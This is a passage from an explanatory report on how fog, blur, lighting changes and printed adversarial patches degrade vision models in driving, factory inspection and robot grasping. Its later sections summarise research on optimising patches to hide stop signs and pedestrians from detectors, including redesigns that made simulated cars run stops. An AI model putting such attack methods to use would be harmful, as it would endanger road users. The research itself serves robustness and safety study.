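The researchers then replaced the pictures with plain black images, and GPT-4o's score rose to 36.5. The table shows the share of multiple-choice perception questions that four of the models answered correctly. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

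| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model did about as well without any visual input. The questions name the camera and give the object's position in the image, which is often enough for a plausible guess. "Going ahead" is also the right answer for most vehicles in ordinary traffic, although the researchers had rebalanced the questions so that this guess would score lower.

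People answered 93.3% of these questions correctly with clean images. Their accuracy fell considerably with corrupted ones, so the corruptions did hide useful information.

A stable score under fog is therefore little evidence of robustness if the model scores just as well on a black image. Ranking fog, blur and brightness by how many points such a model loses also makes no sense. The other two models in the table clearly used the images, so a test with black images can distinguish models that use the images from models that don't.

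The models' answers rarely mentioned poor image quality unless the question did. When the question named the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9.0 percentage points for fog, 8.7 for brightness and 7.0 for motion blur. Some models then answered that they could not tell how the object was moving, which is more useful on a road than a confident guess.

### From missed objects to a worse path

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured how corrupted input affects the path a driving system plans. They gave several systems 5,689 frames from 250 nuScenes scenes and compared each system's planned path for the next three seconds with the human driver's. They repeated this with six simulated weather, lighting and motion corruptions at three severity levels.

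The first number in each cell is the average distance in metres between the two paths. The second is the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would have hit something.

| System | Clean | Brightness | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.56 | 1.18 / 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.38 |
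| OpenEMMA | 0.95 / 0.58 | 1.08 / 0.53 | 1.08 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.22 |

UniAD and VAD plan without a language model, while the other three systems use one. Liao and colleagues rebuilt two of those three, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, from published descriptions.

Motion blur increased UniAD's collision rate ninefold but less than doubled its path error. Path error alone is a poor measure of danger because the same half-metre error may be harmless on an empty road but cause a collision with a parked car in a narrow street.

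Liao and colleagues conclude that systems with a language model are more robust to camera corruption. The effect that DriveBench revealed may explain part of this robustness. DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives its speed and curvature over the previous five. Either could plan a reasonable path on most roads by continuing as before, whatever the cameras show. OpenEMMA's collision rate was slightly lower with corrupted images than with clean ones, which suggests that it made little use of the images. A test with black images would help to show how much these systems rely on the cameras.

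The collision rates come from recorded scenes in which the car never follows the planned path. In real traffic, a car could correct a bad plan a tenth of a second later, or a series of small errors could add up. The figures are therefore better for comparing corruptions than for predicting crashes.

### Fog, blur and brightness do not rank alike

Among fog, motion blur and brightness, motion blur was the most harmful for UniAD, VAD and nearly all the RoboBEV detectors, while fog and brightness caused similar losses. Motion blur was the least harmful of the three for DriveVLM and the camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM. Among all the corruptions tested, the most harmful was snow for most RoboBEV detectors, motion blur for UniAD, and darkness for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM.

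The ranking also depends on how strong researchers make each effect. RoboBEV sets motion blur by its radius, 15 to 20 pixels, and brightness by an added amount of 0.2 to 0.5. These settings are not matched for severity or for how often they occur on the road. A shorter blur and a stronger brightness change could reverse the order. RoboBEV's fog settings also do not include distance, so its fog may make distant objects too easy to find.

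How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's scores. Xie and colleagues found that motion blur hardly changed the overall distribution of pixel values in the RoboBEV images but lowered scores a lot. Brightness and fog changed the distribution much more but lowered scores less.

Michaelis and colleagues had seen the same pattern on PASCAL VOC, where their detector tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more (correlation 0.45). Their explanation is that fog and brightness changes leave local structure mostly intact. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but disrupts the small patterns that the first filters respond to.

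A safety engineer cannot test a detector under one corruption, such as fog, and assume that the others are milder. To rank them by severity, the engineer has to test the system the car will use, at the corruption strengths its cameras and roads produce.

### How well simulated weather predicts real weather

Almost all of these figures come from simulated corruptions, but two of the studies also tested detectors on real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear or daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos, and tested it on images from other conditions. For RoboBEV, Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, which estimates objects' 3D positions from single images, on daytime or dry scenes from nuScenes.

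| Share of score kept in real conditions | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN on BDD100K (mAP) | 99% | 85% | 72% |
| FCOS3D on nuScenes (NDS) | 83% | not tested | 22% |

FCOS3D's mAP fell from 30.5 by day to 1.6 at night, which shows that severe failures also occur on real images, not only in exaggerated simulations. Some of the loss may not be due to image quality, because the night scenes also show different streets and traffic.

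Measured losses in rain are much smaller, partly because of how the images are labelled. Michaelis and colleagues note that many BDD100K images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads, so a detector's keeping 99% of its score on such images does not show that it works in heavy rain.

Neither study tested a detector in real fog. The BDD100K test set included only 13 foggy images, too few for a reliable score. The nearest evidence is the small study by Taylor and colleagues, in which YOLOv8x missed more objects at night than in fog. Darkness was also worse than fog in RoboBEV.

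Xie and colleagues also checked their simulations by comparing the pixel distributions of simulated and real images, and found similar trends. One of their sources was ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in bad weather with matching photographs of the same places in good conditions. This is weak support because they count Foggy Cityscapes as real data, although its fog is simulated, and because their own results show that pixel distributions do not predict how much a detector's performance drops.

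A better test is whether training that helps against simulated corruption also helps in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues used the texture study's method to repaint copies of the training images, added them to the training set, and calculated the scores again. The table shows how much of each loss this recovered.

| Test | Clean score | Score before | Score after | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
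| 15 simulated corruptions, Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real snow, BDD100K | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| Real night, BDD100K | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

The training helped in every case, but less in real conditions than in simulated ones. RoboBEV reports similar results. Adding simulated corruptions to FCOS3D's training raised its NDS from 0.085 to 0.125 at night, still less than a third of its daytime score, and only from 0.320 to 0.330 in rain.

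Simulations thus seem to show correctly whether a change to a detector helps, but not by how much. It is also unclear whether they identify the best detector for real weather, because each of these real-weather tests used only one detector. Researchers could check this by running twenty detectors on both simulated and real fog and comparing the rankings. Until then, a figure such as "51% of the score at 150 m visibility" is only a simulation-based estimate of what a car will miss on a foggy road.

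### Why lasting corruption is worse than a missed frame

None of these scores distinguishes a pedestrian missed in a single frame from one missed in many consecutive frames. A tracker can usually fill in a single miss from her last position and speed, since at 1.5 m/s she moves 5 cm between frames at 30 frames per second. After a second without a detection, she may have stopped or turned, and the estimate can be off by 1.5 m or more.

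The effect of a given miss rate therefore depends on whether the misses come one after another. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 20% of frames, and each miss is independent of the last. The chance that it misses the same pedestrian ten times in a row, or for a third of a second, is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that fog hides one pedestrian in five completely, while the detector finds the others in every frame. It still misses 20% overall, but the chance of ten misses in a row is one in five. Recall is 80% in both cases.

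Fog also causes the detector to miss pedestrians before the tracker has started a track for them. These misses are the most harmful because a tracker can extend an existing track through a short gap, but it can't start one without a detection.

As an example, take a hypothetical detector that needs half of a pedestrian's normal contrast to find her. With a visibility of 150 m, the fog equation gives the distance at which she becomes detectable:

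*d* = ln 2 / *β* = 0.693 / 0.02 ≈ 35 m

A car approaching at 50 km/h from 100 m away misses her for 4.7 seconds, or about 140 frames, and first detects her at 35 m. It can still stop, because it needs only 21 m by the earlier calculation. At 100 km/h, it misses her for 2.3 seconds and also first detects her at 35 m, but it needs 74 m to stop. Tracking would not help, because every frame before that point lacks the same information.

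Real misses fall between these two patterns. A pothole or a flash of glare affects a few frames, while dirt on the lens can hide the same part of the view for an hour. Motion blur in the dark lasts as long as the camera needs a long exposure.

Many BEV networks combine features from earlier frames with the current ones, which can help even when the corruption lasts. Xie and colleagues measured how far BEVFormer's internal features moved from their clean values over a series of corrupted frames. The error grew from frame to frame as the corrupted features accumulated, but it stayed smaller than it was without features from earlier frames.

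The benefit of adding long memory to SOLOFusion depends on the corruption. With both short and long memory, the model kept 64% of its score when frames were missing, compared with 56% with short memory alone. In fog, it kept 83% with both and 77% with short memory alone, but in snow it kept 26% and 27%. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *RESBev* that combining frames can carry errors forward if a disturbance persists.

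To measure how long a detector loses an object, researchers need video in which the corruption lasts, such as the clips in *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026). Aher filmed roads in Michigan through a windscreen on two days in April 2026 and selected ten clips of 128 frames, each about 4.3 seconds long. He applied twelve simulated corruptions to each clip at five severity levels, producing 600 corrupted clips. The corruptions include fog, motion blur, defocus, glare, overexposure and underexposure.

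DRIVE-C has no object-detector results so far and no bounding-box labels. Its only baseline is a network that predicts a camera-health score between 0 and 1, which Aher calculates from the type and severity of the corruption. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the correct scores. They tracked the severity of motion blur well, with a correlation of 0.73, but barely tracked that of defocus, at 0.12. On average, the network rated clips with mildly reduced light as healthier than clean ones.

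The clips could still be useful for testing detectors. Every corrupted frame aligns pixel for pixel with a clean frame, so a researcher could run a detector on both clips and count how many frames in a row it loses each object in the corrupted one. This would not reveal objects the detector misses in both, and ten short scenes are too few to estimate a failure rate for everyday driving.

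## Corrupted images in factory and warehouse robots

A factory robot sees most objects from closer up than a car does, works under lighting its owner chose, and can usually stop without causing an accident. The corruptions that matter and the consequences of missing an object are therefore different from those on the road.

Ordinary fog would hardly affect such a robot. At a visibility of 150 m, as in the road examples, a worker 5 m from the camera keeps 90% of her contrast. Steam ten times as thick, with a visibility of 15 m, would leave her with 37%. Steam can be that thick beside a washing station, but only in a small cloud. If the cloud is 1 m deep and has an attenuation coefficient *β* of 2 per metre, an object behind it keeps exp(−2), or 14%, of its contrast, whether the object is 2 m or 20 m from the camera. Disinfectant fog, smoke and airborne dust have a similar effect, and dust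 on the lens stays until someone cleans it off.

Indoor lighting is steadier than daylight, but it still changes. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lists ageing lamps and stray light as causes on production lines, along with shifts in the product's position and the camera's angle or focus. Polished metal makes such changes worse because it reflects lamps like a mirror, and the reflection moves whenever the part, lamp or camera moves. Vibration from nearby machines or the robot's own arm adds motion blur.

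The consequences of an error depend on the task. When an inspection system makes an error, it discards a good part or lets a bad one through. A robot that misses its grip can often try again, though it may drop or damage something. If a robot fails to detect a person, it may injure them.

### Inspecting parts under changed light

A factory cannot photograph every defect in advance, so engineers usually train inspection software only on images of good parts. The software then marks anything that looks different. SuperAD (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works in four steps.

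1. For each product, it selects 16 varied photographs of good examples.
2. A large pretrained network converts every small region of these photographs into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
3. The program does the same with a new photograph and finds the most similar stored region for each new one.
4. It marks regions that have no close match as possible defects.

A shadow or bright reflection that appears in none of the 16 photographs can therefore look like a defect.

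The German machine-vision company MVTec built a dataset to measure this problem, introduced in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains more than 8,000 photographs of eight products, including rice, fabric, cans and sheet metal. Two hidden test sets show the same scenes. In the first, the lighting matches the training photographs. In the second, each photograph has one of four to six lighting set-ups, chosen at random, and most of these set-ups are missing from the training data. The changes in light are real, and because the scenes are the same, any drop in score from the first set to the second must come from the light. The night-time driving tests could not isolate the effect of light, because their night scenes also showed different streets.

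A 2025 competition scored entries on how well they outlined the defects, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2·*P*·*R* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is precision and *R* is recall, both counted here in pixels instead of boxes. If a defect covers 2,000 pixels and the software marks 1,000, half of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25, and F1 is 0.33, or 33%. Calculating F1 requires choosing a single threshold, as the software would need on a production line.

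The table shows some of the results that Heckler-Kram and colleagues report. ISVL won the competition, SuperAD came fourth, and the other four are older methods that the organisers used for comparison.

| Method | F1, regular light | F1, mixed light | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| RD | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
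| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |

MSFlow was the best of the seven older methods in regular light, but three of the others scored higher in mixed light. A factory that chose its software by testing under constant light could easily pick the wrong one. PatchCore lost only 8% of its score, but that score was already very low in regular light. The mixed set also includes some photographs in regular light, so the losses in changed light alone are probably larger than those in the table.

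The effect of a lighting change evidently depends on the combination of product and software. SuperAD's score on cans fell from 17.3% in regular light to 1.9% in mixed light, but its score on reflective sheet metal barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.7%. On rice, EfficientAD's score fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, while SuperAD's stayed at about 61%.

Part of the loss may come from a threshold that no longer fits. AU-PRO, another score for outlining defects, averages over many thresholds. SuperAD's AU-PRO fell by less than 4% in mixed light, compared with 10% for its F1, so a better threshold might recover much of its loss. MSFlow's AU-PRO fell by 51%, so the threshold is probably a minor cause of its loss.

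Lighting is also only part of what makes these photographs difficult. Four of the five ranked entries in the competition built on INP-Former, which summarises the normal patterns in each photograph as a few "prototypes" and marks whatever it cannot reconstruct from them. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, trained it on MVTec's older dataset and on the new one. It rated a randomly chosen defective part as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 99.7% of the time on the older dataset and 63.4% of the time on the new one. Guessing would give 50%. Most of this gap cannot come from changed light, because INP-Former's AU-PRO was only 34.5% in regular light and fell to 28.5% in mixed light.

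Liang and Osorio Rivera also found that reducing the number of prototypes from the default six to one raised AU-PRO to 37.1% in regular light and 34.0% in mixed light, which halved the relative loss from the lighting change. On the older datasets, a single prototype gave the worst results of any setting they tried. They cannot explain the difference, and they trained with each setting only once, but the result suggests that tuning software on clean, evenly lit images can make it more fragile on other images.

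The F1 score does not show whether the software raised false alarms or missed defects. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn mainly of false alarms, which make the line reject good parts. Zhang and colleagues show typical examples of both errors. SuperAD marked air bubbles and bright reflections as defects, and it overlooked blurred objects and defects in which something was missing. Staff will soon notice if the line rejects more parts than usual, but a part with a missed defect can leave the factory without anyone knowing.

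Precise defect outlines also matter less if the production line only has to accept or reject whole parts. When Zhang and colleagues calculated F1 for whole images, SuperAD scored 70.2% in regular light and 74.4% in mixed light. The unfamiliar light may have made SuperAD flag more parts, catching more defective ones but also some good ones.

It is unclear whether the best entries could run fast enough for a real production line. They use large networks and images of at least 448 by 448 pixels, and none of the teams stated how long its software takes per image. Another competition used MVTec's dataset in 2026, so the 2025 winner may no longer hold the best score.

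### Picking up objects

A robot has to know where a part is to within a few millimetres to pick it up. The gripper camera in the defocus example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so one pixel covers 0.2 mm on a box 20 cm away, and the 10-pixel blur spreads each edge over 2 mm. An error of that size would not matter for lifting a carton, but it could stop a robot from fitting a pin into a hole.

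Traditional systems calculate a grasp point and then move the arm there. Many experimental robots instead use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the arm's movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models in a simulator on tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket, changing one condition at a time.

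- For light, they varied the lamp's colour and direction, the strength of reflections, and whether objects cast shadows.
- For image noise, they added motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of patterned glass.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Changed light | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
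| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 17.6% |

Four of these models completed at least 94% of tasks under normal conditions, but 25% to 79% with image noise. Noise reduced success more than changed light did for eight of the ten models, though for π₀ the difference was tiny. Fei and colleagues give one combined figure for noise, so their results do not separate the effects of fog and blur.

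OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 percentage points in changed light when the robot had a second camera on its wrist, and 27 when it didn't. Fei and colleagues explain that the wrist camera sees the object from close up, where a change of lighting alters the view less. When they replaced the other camera's images with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43 to 67% of tasks, but almost none when both cameras were blacked out. These robot models therefore use their images, unlike some of the driving models in DriveBench, which answered questions just as well without images.

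However, the models also seem to rely on objects being in their usual places. Their success rate fell sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target object, even when the image was clear. A model that relies on the soup tin's usual position may need only a rough view to find it. This could make the models look more robust to blur than they would be in a warehouse, where parcels lie in a different position each time.

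Two corruptions together did more damage than their separate effects would predict. OpenVLA-OFT kept 88% of its success in changed light (85.8 / 97.1) and 79% with image noise (76.7 / 97.1). If these effects simply multiplied, it would complete

97.1% × 0.88 × 0.79 ≈ 68%

of tasks with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes 2,000 times each and consistently found lower success than this kind of calculation predicts. A dusty lens and a failing lamp may therefore be harder to handle together than separate tests of each would suggest.

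Some newer models cope better with changed light. On the final version of the same benchmark, the model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) completed 98.3% of tasks in changed light and 84.0% with image noise. However, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports only 86.8% in changed light, less than the 92.7% that one of the 2025 models achieved. Fei and colleagues retrained that 2025 model on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 78.6% to 89.3% with image noise, but only from 92.7% to 94.9% in changed light, where it had less room to improve.

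*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) provides separate results for some of the corruptions. It tested Nvidia's robot model GR00T-N1.7 at three strengths of each.

| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness change | 62% | 66.5% | 61% |
| Defocus | 67% | 64% | 47% |
| Camera shake | 66% | 64% | 31.5% |

Stronger brightness changes had little effect on the success rate, while strong camera shake halved it. Motion blur also reduced performance more than brightness changes did in most of the driving tests, although the two corruptions were not matched in strength in either comparison.

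All these results come from simulated tabletops with household objects. They can show that a model depends on a clear image, but not how often a robot would drop a part in a real factory with steam, dust and oily metal.

### Keeping robots away from people

Factories traditionally use fences to keep people away from strong robots. Haque and colleagues describe a future shop floor without fences, where cameras track workers and mobile robots and software calculates the distances between them. This approach is called speed and separation monitoring. InMotion's *Cobot Safety* explains that the robot changes its speed according to its distance from a person and stops if that distance falls below a minimum.

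The minimum, or protective distance, has to cover everything that happens before the robot comes to rest. In simplified form, it is

*S* = *v*ₕ·(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ·*T*ᵣ + *B* + *Z*

- *v*ₕ is the speed at which the person walks towards the robot.
- *v*ᵣ is the speed at which the robot moves towards the person.
- *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the person reaches the protective distance until the robot starts to brake.
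- *T*ₛ is the time the robot then needs to stop.
- *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- *Z* is the uncertainty in the measured positions of both.

Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards her at 1 m/s. The robot normally reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s, during which it travels 0.15 m. The uncertainty in their positions is 0.1 m. Now suppose steam delays detection by 0.5 s.

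| Part of the protective distance | Clear air | Detection 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's movement | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 0.99 m | 2.29 m |

During the delay, the worker covers an extra 0.8 m and the robot another 0.5 m. If the engineers set the protective distance at 0.99 m based on tests in clear air, the two collide in less than 0.4 s, before the robot begins to brake.

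Setting the distance at 2.29 m would prevent this, but the robot would then stop whenever someone passed 2 m away. The longer distance would also help only if the delay never exceeded 0.5 s. A steam cloud that hides the worker for ten seconds would require a distance of more than 26 m, which very few factories have room for.

Corruption can also increase the uncertainty *Z*. If blur makes the software place the worker 30 cm farther away than she is, the protective distance has to grow by 30 cm.

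Haque and colleagues tested their method for cleaning up corrupted images on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, ships and trucks but no people. Their experiment supports the general point that fog and brightness changes cause errors. However, they did not measure how much steam or changing light delays the detection of a worker, so their shop-floor scenario remains a plausible prediction.

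### Safety rules and backup sensors

The international standard for robot installations is ISO 10218-2, whose current edition dates from February 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, it now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people, though ISO still describes that specification as a complement to the standard. According to *Robotics*, iTeh Standards' summary of the new edition, the standard covers how well safety functions must perform, how they detect faults, and the minimum distances an installation needs.

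Performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), specify how reliable a safety function must be. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the old edition often required level d regardless of the robot or its use, whereas the new one sets a level for each safety function based on the risk. A camera that stops a heavy welding arm would therefore probably need a higher level than one that slows a small, weak robot.

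In thick steam, a camera system that protects people can miss someone even when its sensor, cable and computer all work. A fault check that looks only for broken components would not stop the robot. Besides reliable electronics, a manufacturer that relies on such a system therefore needs evidence that it detects people in the worst conditions on site, or that the robot stops when the image is too poor.

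Many robot installations protect workers with a separate safety sensor, such as a laser scanner or a light curtain, rather than relying on a neural network. The sensor can stop the robot directly, regardless of the network's output. The network may still guide the robot and slow it early to avoid unnecessary stops. If the network fails to detect a worker in steam, the robot approaches at full speed until the safety sensor stops it, which causes a delay but should not injure anyone.

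Laser scanners and light curtains also need a clear path for their light, but a light curtain stops the machine when something blocks its beams, so thick steam is more likely to cause a needless stop than a missed person. IBF Solutions lists power and force limiting among the permitted ways for people and robots to work together. This method keeps the force of any contact low enough to avoid injury, so it does not depend on the robot detecting the person.

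Haque and colleagues warn that corrupted images could make a robot malfunction, damage equipment or harm people. A worker the robot missed would be injured only if the corruption hid her for long enough and every other protection was missing or failed. Haque and colleagues cite no such accident, and the inspection and gripping studies include no accident data. Investigators could confirm such a case only if the robot had stored its camera images, because any steam would probably have cleared before they arrived.

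## Natural corruptions compared with printed adversarial patches

Haque and colleagues have no accident data, so they support their warning with a five-step argument that compares corrupted images with deliberate attacks.

1. Much of the research on the robustness of neural networks concerns adversarial examples, which researchers make by altering an image file.
2. A real-time system takes its images from a live camera, so an attacker has to print the altered image and place it in view.
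3. This requirement limits what attackers can do to such a system.
4. Fog, blur and changes of light reach the camera without a print.
5. Corruptions can therefore be a larger threat.

The argument is only about access to the camera, not about frequency, failure rates or harm. Haque and colleagues assert the conclusion without testing it, and their CIFAR-10 experiments include no adversarial patch for comparison. The claim that corruptions "can be" the larger threat is also hard to refute, because a single case, such as a foggy road with no attackers, would make it true.

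### From an image file to a printed patch

To make a patch, an attacker needs a detector to optimise it against, preferably the one in the target car.

1. A program pastes a pattern onto the target object, such as a stop sign, in many photographs, varying its size, angle and brightness.
2. It runs the detector and records how confidently the detector still finds the sign.
3. It adjusts the pattern's colours in the direction that lowers this confidence on average.
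4. After many rounds, the attacker prints the pattern.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, summarise the common core of such attacks as a search for the pattern *p* that minimises

E[*L*(*M*(*p*, *O*, *s*, *B*))]

- *M* is the picture that results from putting the pattern on object *O*, scaling the object to *s* pixels and placing it in background *B*.
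- *L* is the loss, which is low when the detector misses the object.
- E is the average over many sizes *s*.

The averaging is necessary because the patch's appearance to the camera keeps changing on the street. A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and a camera blends details smaller than a pixel. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from the blur examples, a spot 1 cm wide covers 2 pixels at 5 m but only a quarter of a pixel at 40 m. Seen from 45 degrees to the side, the pattern appears 71% as wide. Low sun can wash out half of it and leave the rest in shadow.

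*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) states that patches optimised for the attack alone are hard to fabricate or fail under real viewing conditions. Attackers therefore also penalise abrupt colour changes and colours that do not print well. The paper also notes that real-world tests are usually limited and only illustrate the effect.

In an early demonstration, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (*Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, 2017) put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it. The detector YOLO missed the sign in almost every frame until the camera was about 1 m away. To fool a detector, they had to simulate a wider range of viewing conditions than for a classifier. The stickers worked less well on Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to optimise the stickers.

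A fixed pattern also does less damage than an attack that can change every frame. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested both on networks that plan a car's path and reported a collision rate of 13.6% with a fixed patch and 38.4% with a digital attack. Both figures come from a driving benchmark, so real printing and lighting would probably reduce the patch's rate further. A 13.6% collision rate is still dangerous, but the difference supports Haque and colleagues' point that a live camera limits attackers.

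### Patches against cars on sale

Researchers can download a detector and test a patch on it thousands of times, but they have no access to the network in a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car, though a test of one car can't show how common the weakness is.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from popular brands in the United States. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with three published patch designs, RP2, SIB and FTE. Because they could not inspect the cars' software, they optimised each design on two public detectors and tested whether the patches also worked on the cars.

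One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Six patches per pair made 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine.

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The patch had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested transfer between research detectors.

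Two of the test conditions may make patches look weaker than they are. With only three runs, a patch that works a fifth of the time would still have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of failing every time. The slow speed also gave the cars unusually long to find the sign. They took about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, which takes less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

The researchers showed each of the four cars a sign for one second, removed it, waited up to 60 seconds and drove past the empty spot. Three cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A fake sign therefore needs to work only once on such a car, but a patch that hides a real sign must work during the whole approach.

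Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If *f* is the attack's success rate in each stretch, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *f*ᵐ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of showing a fake one is 97%. The table gives results from a more detailed version of the first formula for printed patches, each tested on the research detector it was optimised for.

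| Patch design | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The tests on real cars covered only hiding signs, which is the harder attack. For the SIB design on unfamiliar detectors, the same method gives estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for a fake sign. The low success rate of 6.67% in the real-car tests is therefore weak evidence about fake signs.

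Sign memory also cannot explain all of the patches' failures, because the only car without it resisted all six patches and the car that missed its stop signs had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably matter too.

The same memory protects a car in fog. At a visibility of 150 m, a sign 10 m away keeps 82% of its contrast, so a car that fails to detect the sign from farther away may still store it in time to display it. This memory is of little use for detecting pedestrians because they move.

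### From missed frames to a missed stop

A patch that hides a sign in half of all frames may still not make a car run through a junction. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues printed patched stop signs and filmed them on the road from 45 m down to 4 m away. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, then entered these rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and speed control.

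Across the five patch-detector pairs, the patches had an average per-frame success rate of about 45%. Yet the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The patches worked mainly at long distances, so the tracker still picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

The patches caused only part of that 45%. YOLOv2, an older detector, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m, but the success rate counts every miss out to 45 m as a success. The RP2 patch scored 71.2% on this measure, while an unaltered sign would score about 66% based on the clean-sign figures, so the patch added only about five points.

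Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches, concentrating on the distances at which a missed sign would affect braking and matching the sign sizes in the optimisation to those a moving car records. The table shows how often the FTE patch hid the sign from YOLOv5, an open detector released in 2020.

| Distance | Original patch | Redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
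| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 m to brake. The redesigned patch hid the sign almost completely until the car was that close, and the car crossed the stop line in all ten runs. At 30 mph, it crossed the line in 80% of runs. At 25 mph, the car can brake later, and it crossed the line in only 10% of runs even with a specially adjusted patch. Across the tested designs and speeds, the redesign raised the share of missed stops by around 70 percentage points.

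The original result of zero also depended on the simulated car. With other tracker and brake settings, the original FTE patch caused missed stops in an average of 18% of runs at 35 mph, and the redesigned patch in 98%. An earlier patch printed on a T-shirt caused collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%.

The simulator may also make the original patches look weaker than they are, because it drops detections at random and independently in each frame. This makes long gaps rare, whereas a real patch may hide a sign for many frames in a row. On the other hand, the attacker in this study could optimise the patch on the car's own detector, which was not possible with the commercial cars.

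### A patch on a pedestrian's chest

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagree with Haque and colleagues and regard patches as a serious threat to driving systems. They agree, however, that earlier studies overstated the effect. A patch can lower mAP by making the detector draw several small boxes on a pedestrian instead of one accurate box, but a car would still brake for her.

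In one study of adversarial patches, researchers counted an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the image had no detection box touching them. By this measure, their patches succeeded on average in more than 54% of images from seven driving datasets, against detectors they had not used to optimise the patches. They pasted the patches into the images digitally.

Such figures are easier to interpret when compared with results for random patterns. The table shows results for patches optimised on YOLOv2 and tested on three other detectors, averaged over eight image collections. T-SEA is the earlier method that Cao and colleagues built on.

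| Detector | Random pattern | T-SEA | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
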